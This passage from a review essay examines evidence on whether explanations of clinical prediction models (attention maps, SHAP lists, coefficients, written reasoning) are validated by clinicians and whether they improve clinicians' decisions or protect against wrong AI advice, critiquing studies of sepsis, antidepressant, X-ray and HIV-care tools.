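Zhao and colleagues draw inconsistent conclusions. They cite Jain and Wallace, warn that attention maps may be "merely visually plausible" and say that their specialists' ratings are a reason for caution. But in the discussion, they write that the weights offer a "transparent rationale" and let clinicians see which data drove a risk assessment. The ratings can't support that claim, because nobody in the review tested what the network depended on.

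Dingle's (2023) master's thesis, *A Comparison and Analysis of Explainable Clinical Decision Making*, also reports checking its results with a panel of clinical experts. Dingle trained several models to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of 21,139 intensive care stays in MIMIC-III, then compared the coefficients of a logistic regression with the SHAP rankings of neural networks. Both kinds of model prioritized clinically relevant variables, and the more accurate models did so more.

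This is reassuring about the models, but unsurprising. The 17 clinical variables included blood pressure, blood glucose, and a coma scale along with its three parts. Intensive care staff monitor all of these because they matter, so even a random ranking would have put clinically relevant variables near the top. The dataset also had markers for missing values, which might look irrelevant to a clinician even if they predicted death well.

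Dingle recognises that expert opinion is only one way to validate a ranking, and adds a second test, retraining the better models on only the top-ranked 1% to 5% of features. The retrained models had an AUC within about 0.02 of the original, which shows that these features contain most of the useful information. Dingle concludes that they are the ones that matter to the models' decisions, but a retraining test can't establish which features the original models used.

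### When the doctor disagrees with the model

Reviewers' opinions of an explanation may also depend on whether they accept the prediction. *Enhanced language models for predicting and understanding HIV care disengagement* (Wei, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model fine-tuned on Tanzanian health records. The model's predictions include which HIV patients will drop out of care for at least 28 days, and it writes a justification for each prediction. These justifications are ordinary text, not attention weights, but the clinicians' review of them raises the same problem.

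Tanzanian HIV physicians made their own predictions for 20 patients and agreed with the model on 13. They found the justifications sensible in 12 of those 13 cases (92.3%). They judged the justifications not helpful in the other seven cases, although the model was right in four of them and the physicians in three.

Wei and colleagues report the 92.3% in their abstract as a sign of clinical relevance. The figure covers only cases where the physicians had already reached the same conclusion as the model, so it probably overstates how good the justifications were. With only seven disagreements, it is also possible that the model wrote worse justifications for harder patients. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by asking the model to justify both possible outcomes for every patient. If physicians approved whichever text matched their own view, the ratings would mostly measure agreement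 with the prediction.

A doctor has the most to learn from an explanation when the model is right and the doctor is wrong. Explanations that fail in those cases can still score high in a review that averages over all patients.

### What clinicians ask for

Most of these reviews ask clinicians to judge the explanations that a model or attribution method already provides. In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) instead surveyed clinicians about their needs and used the answers to define classes of explanation with specific technical properties for researchers to aim at. Their larger goal was for clinicians to trust reliable models enough to keep using them.

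The word "reliable" is important there because an explanation that makes doctors trust a model more is an improvement only if the model deserves that trust. The reviews described above can't show whether it does. Asking clinicians what they need is useful for finding out whether a list of weights or coefficients addresses their questions.

The ratings suggest that explanations often don't fully help clinicians decide what to do, even when they reflect sound medicine. The specialists in the rehabilitation study scored attention maps lower for being actionable than for agreeing with what they knew. Yeo and colleagues' panel recorded 18 ties when judging which text was more useful for deciding next steps, compared with seven when judging which text better identified clinical concepts.

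*L-VISP* (Floricel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual display for an LSTM that predicts head and neck cancer patients' symptoms a year after radiotherapy, using records of 937 patients. The display includes maps of which earlier symptoms and time points mattered most. These maps come from a second LSTM designed to be interpretable, so they are not direct evidence about the network that makes the predictions.

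Two data modellers and an oncologist, all co-authors, evaluated the display in group sessions. The maps linked the prediction for swallowing problems to tooth problems, which nobody had expected. The oncologist said the link needed further investigation but suggested possible reasons, such as choking, pain or a sore mouth. Those reasons are sensible ideas for a study of patients, but they don't help to establish whether the predicting network used tooth problems. The modellers could have checked that by changing the tooth problem ratings in the network's input.

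The paper takes the evaluators' comments as evidence that they trusted the system, but this evidence is weak because the evaluators had helped to develop it. The oncologist's account of what he wanted is more informative, because it went against what the modellers found most interesting. He had little interest in how the LSTM worked. He wanted to pick a group of patients and see how likely they were to have severe symptoms, and said he could show such results to colleagues and even to patients.

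Floricel and colleagues therefore gave the two kinds of user different screens. Modellers see the importance maps, which they use to look for faults in the network. The screen for work with clinicians leaves out the maps and shows predicted and actual symptoms for the group of patients the user selects.

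## Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

Clinicians can like an explanation without making better decisions because of it. To test whether an explanation helps, researchers have to compare decisions made with a prediction alone to decisions made with the same prediction plus an explanation. Such experiments have had mixed results, and in several of them explanations did little or nothing to protect clinicians from wrong advice. Most of the experiments described here showed clinicians image heat maps, short lists of variables or written reasoning, and none showed them attention weights or LASSO coefficients.

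### Why the test has to include wrong advice

Suppose a model gives the right advice for 80 of 100 patients, and an explanation makes doctors 10 percentage points more likely to follow any advice, right or wrong. If decisions are correct when doctors follow right advice or reject wrong advice, and wrong otherwise, eight decisions change from wrong to correct and two from correct to wrong. Accuracy rises by six points, although the doctors have become no better at telling good advice from bad. If the model were right for only 40 patients, the same explanation would correct four decisions and make six wrong.

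A useful explanation should make doctors more likely to follow right advice and less likely to follow wrong advice, an error called overreliance. Researchers who test only an accurate model can conclude that an explanation helped doctors understand the advice when it only persuaded them to follow it. They need to include both right and wrong advice and report the results for each separately.

### A heat map that gave the bias away

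Jabbour and colleagues tested this with chest X-rays in a study published in JAMA in 2023. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith's account of the study for the researchers' university. They diagnosed patients who had acute respiratory failure, with and without a model's ratings for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician saw nine cases, and the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations and 231 to see only the ratings.

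The researchers had deliberately trained some models to be biased, including one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The explanation was a heat map showing the areas of the X-ray that led to the model's rating. For the biased models, it highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density due to old age. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from a baseline of about 73%. The last figure comes from Healthcare Dive, which reports that heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss.

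| | Rating alone | Rating and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | about −9 |

The 2.3-point improvement was not statistically significant, and even if the effect is real, the heat maps undid only a fifth of the damage. An explanation can be faithful and still fail to help. These heat maps pointed to the right fault, and a clinician who saw highlighted bones could in principle have worked out that the model was using age, but only by recognising what the map marked and realising what that implied about the model.

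This result may not fully apply to a list of contributions. "Age 84: +1.5" is much easier to read than a bright patch over a rib, so a doctor might spot the same bias sooner. But the doctor would still have to judge whether the model was right to use age.

### Wrong advice about antidepressants

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) tested text explanations in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*. They asked 220 US clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose an antidepressant in 17 invented cases. Twelve cases came with a recommendation, which was wrong a third of the time, and five came without one. Five specialists had scored each drug for each case as 0 (worst), 0.5 or 1 (best), and a clinician's accuracy was the average score of the drugs chosen.

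The recommendations came in four versions. The first had no explanation, and the second had a placebo, a sentence that said only that the advice was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. The third listed four features of the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction, and the fourth gave relevant prescribing rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. The clinicians scored 0.357 without any recommendation.

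| | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Patient's features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Someone who followed every recommendation would have scored 0.667. The clinicians averaged 0.356 with recommendations, almost the same as without them. Correct recommendations helped them only a little, and incorrect ones hurt them more.

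When the advice was wrong, clinicians scored lowest with the feature list, and it was the only version significantly below their unaided score. The fair comparison is with wrong advice and no explanation, and the 95% intervals overlap widely (0.214 to 0.310 with the list and 0.250 to 0.345 without), so the result doesn't show that the list made wrong advice more harmful. The safer conclusion is that the list did not help clinicians notice the mistake.

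Jacobs and colleagues simulated the recommendations, so the lists did not come from a real model and their faithfulness could not be tested. The experiment tests the effect of the format, which closely resembles the "top reasons" that some medical record software shows beside a risk score. A list from a real model might help clinicians more if it exposed a fault in that model.

The study also gives a reason to distrust usefulness ratings. Clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning tended to rate the recommendations as more useful but followed them less often. Those who called themselves extremely familiar chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar at all.

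### Advice on treating sepsis

Two experiments used the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. It sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends for each group the treatment estimated from past records to reduce deaths the most.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) retrained the system on MIMIC-IV and asked 24 intensive care clinicians to treat four patients each while thinking aloud. The clinicians chose the first patient's treatment without the AI. For the second patient they saw a recommendation in words, and for the third they also saw a SHAP chart of five variables. For the fourth, they saw a chart comparing five possible treatments.

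On seven-point scales, clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful with the SHAP chart than with words alone, and rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. But their choices matched the recommendation about 42% of the time whichever version they saw, compared with 33% when they saw no recommendation. Each percentage comes from only 24 decisions, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Clinicians also saw the versions in a fixed order, so some of the rise in ratings may reflect growing familiarity with the tool.

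The SHAP chart showed why the system had put the patient in a particular group, but not why it recommended that treatment for the group. One senior doctor had expected the recommendation to depend on central venous pressure but saw blood urea nitrogen on the chart instead, and described spending extra mental energy guessing where the advice came from. The clinicians also tended to rate the cases as harder when they had explanations, and the difference was significant with the chart of alternative treatments.

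Agreement with the AI was also a crude measure of its influence. Twelve of the clinicians tended to accept only parts of the advice, for instance giving the fluids but postponing the vasopressor. Sivaraman and colleagues call this negotiation. Seven ignored the AI throughout, three accepted each recommendation whole or rejected it, and two always accepted some part.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) measured how much AI recommendations changed the doses doctors prescribed. In the study, 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed for 16 patients. Compared with prescriptions made without advice, an AI recommendation shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour, and a recommendation with a list of important variables shifted it by 85 ml an hour. The shift in vasopressor dose was the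 same with and without the list. Doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5, and their ratings did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice. Nagendran and colleagues therefore doubt that self-reports, such as scores out of 5, are a valid way to evaluate explanations.

Neither experiment can show whether the doctors treated patients better, because nobody knows the best dose for an individual patient. In both, the AI's advice influenced doctors more than the explanations did. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a physical simulation in which some of the AI's suggestions were unsafe, doctors changed their prescription after seeing the suggestion in 105 of 228 trials.

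### The evidence from 2026

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies published up to May 2025, each with at least 30 health professionals. Thirteen tested whether explanations changed performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations were more likely to lower performance when the AI was wrong, because they led clinicians to accept its mistakes.

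A count like this gives small and large studies equal weight, and "no effect" may only mean that a study had too few participants to detect one. The review also provides little evidence about risk scores on hospital wards. Of the 45 studies, 29 used images or video, three concerned triage or risk assessment, and two took place in real clinical settings. *Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026) pools randomised trials, but it examines whether AI support improves diagnosis, not whether explaining the AI does.

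Among the newer experiments, the clearest positive result is for step-by-step written reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned radiologists to different explanation formats and collected 2,020 assessments. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that accuracy was 5.0 points higher with the model's standard output than with no AI, and 2.5 points higher with a list of alternative diagnoses, though neither was clearly different from no AI. Accuracy with step-by-step reasoning was 7.2 points higher than with the standard output, or about 12 points higher than with no AI.

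Radiologists can check such reasoning against the image, one claim at a time. As in medical coding, the reasoning may help them even if it isn't faithful to the model. A list of weights contains no argument to check, so this result provides little evidence about whether coefficients or attention weights help clinicians.

Written explanations don't always help either. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a dermatology experiment that compared showing only a prediction and its confidence with showing similar images, heat maps or text from a language model. Digital Health Insights, apparently describing the same experiment, reports that clinicians' accuracy improved by 17.7% with the text and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, though the difference was not significant. Clinicians were better than lay people at resisting explanations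 that conflicted with their own judgement.

Explanations may also help some clinicians more than others. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that internal medicine and emergency doctors read chest X-rays significantly better with annotated advice, while radiologists improved only slightly. An annotation shows less experienced readers where to look, and they can then check whether anything is there.

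Fewer experiments have used patient records. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients without AI, with a recommended dose, and with a recommended dose and an explanation. Agreement with an expert panel improved slightly but not significantly, and this sample of clinicians was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* used a model of deterioration risk and found that clinicians valued all three types of explanation tested. Given the results of Nagendran and colleagues, this is weak evidence that the explanations improve decisions.

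### When people can see the coefficients

The closest test of displaying coefficients was done with lay people. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. Some saw its coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two variables (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between the groups came from the display.

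Participants who saw the two-variable model's coefficients were best at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it better. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-variable model as a black box. Following the model more closely would have made their estimates for ordinary apartments more accurate, because its predictions were better than their own.

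The model also made a mistake that should have been visible in its coefficients. It added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. In the first two experiments, participants who could see the coefficients corrected this error less than those who couldn't.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those shown coefficients then corrected its errors better than those shown coefficients in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients essentially disappeared. So the harm came at least partly from the display and the order of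 the steps, which software designers can change. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers also found that people who saw all eight coefficients did worst at simulating the model and at estimating the prices of ordinary apartments, and LASSO models often have more than eight coefficients.

Clinicians know far more about patients than these participants knew about apartments, so they may be better at noticing an unusual case. But they have less time, and a coefficient in log-odds is harder to interpret than one in dollars.

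The experiments with SHAP-style lists are probably a better guide to how doctors would respond to a LASSO model's contributions, though not to a ranking of its coefficients. The X-ray heat map is the nearest comparison for attention weights. Both mark a location without showing what the model found there. A map of raw attention weights may also mark the wrong hours, so a doctor who relied on it could make worse decisions than one who ignored it.

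### Should hospitals insist on explanations?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to bring trust, transparency or protection from bias to decisions about individual patients. They want thorough validation to come first, with tests of how well a model performs on patients from its own hospital and from others. Their best argument is that someone looking at the explanation of a single case usually cannot tell whether it is sensible, and falls back on intuition.

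In HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Babic and colleagues make a related argument that after-the-fact explanations of black boxes produce only "ersatz understanding". That objection doesn't apply to a LASSO model's contributions, which are exact. But a doctor can misjudge even an exact explanation, so the argument of Ghassemi and colleagues still applies.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that this problem mostly concerns images. A single pixel means nothing, so nobody can be sure the model recognised the same kidney the doctor did. A variable in a health record has a clear meaning, so a doctor who learns that glucose and body mass index drove a score can consider whether that makes sense.

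The experiments give this reply little support so far. The studies by Jacobs, Nagendran, Sivaraman and their colleagues all used variables with clear meanings, and none found that explanations improved decisions. The doctor who was puzzled by blood urea nitrogen knew exactly what it measures but not why the model used it, and a list of variables doesn't give that reason.

Cinà and colleagues are more convincing about uses away from the bedside. They argue that developers needn't choose between validation and explanation, and point out that explanations can help them discard an implausible model before it reaches a trial. Validation on stored records can miss errors that the model shares with those records. Malcom and Smith quote an example from Jenna Wiens, a senior researcher on the X-ray study, of a hospital that underdiagnoses heart failure in women. A model trained there may learn that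 being female lowers the risk, and it will look accurate when tested against the same hospital's diagnoses. A committee that saw a negative coefficient for female sex would at least have a reason to question it, as the team that found the asthma rule did. The experiments described here don't test this use, because their participants all judged single cases.

Cinà and colleagues compare readers' mistakes with explanations to researchers' frequent misuse of p-values, which they consider no reason to abandon p-values. They propose training as the remedy. The few relevant studies are discouraging. Jackson and colleagues found one in which teaching clinicians about AI did not change their trust in it, and others in which knowing more about AI made no difference to performance or lowered it. Changing the display looks more promising, given the results when participants made their own estimates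 first. Cinà and colleagues have also moderated their claim. The 2022 preprint of *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* called explainable AI "our main tool against loss of control", and the published version calls it "a useful tool".

Many clinicians seem to want evidence of benefit as well. Several clinicians in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues said they would decide whether to trust such a system based on published research on patients' outcomes, before using it. That evidence is hard to collect, because a trial can show a benefit only if clinicians act on the advice, and many won't do so until a trial has shown a benefit. The results are also harder to interpret when clinicians accept only part of the advice. If a doctor gives the recommended fluids at once and the vasopressor two hours later, recording only "followed" or "not followed" will misrepresent the AI's contribution.
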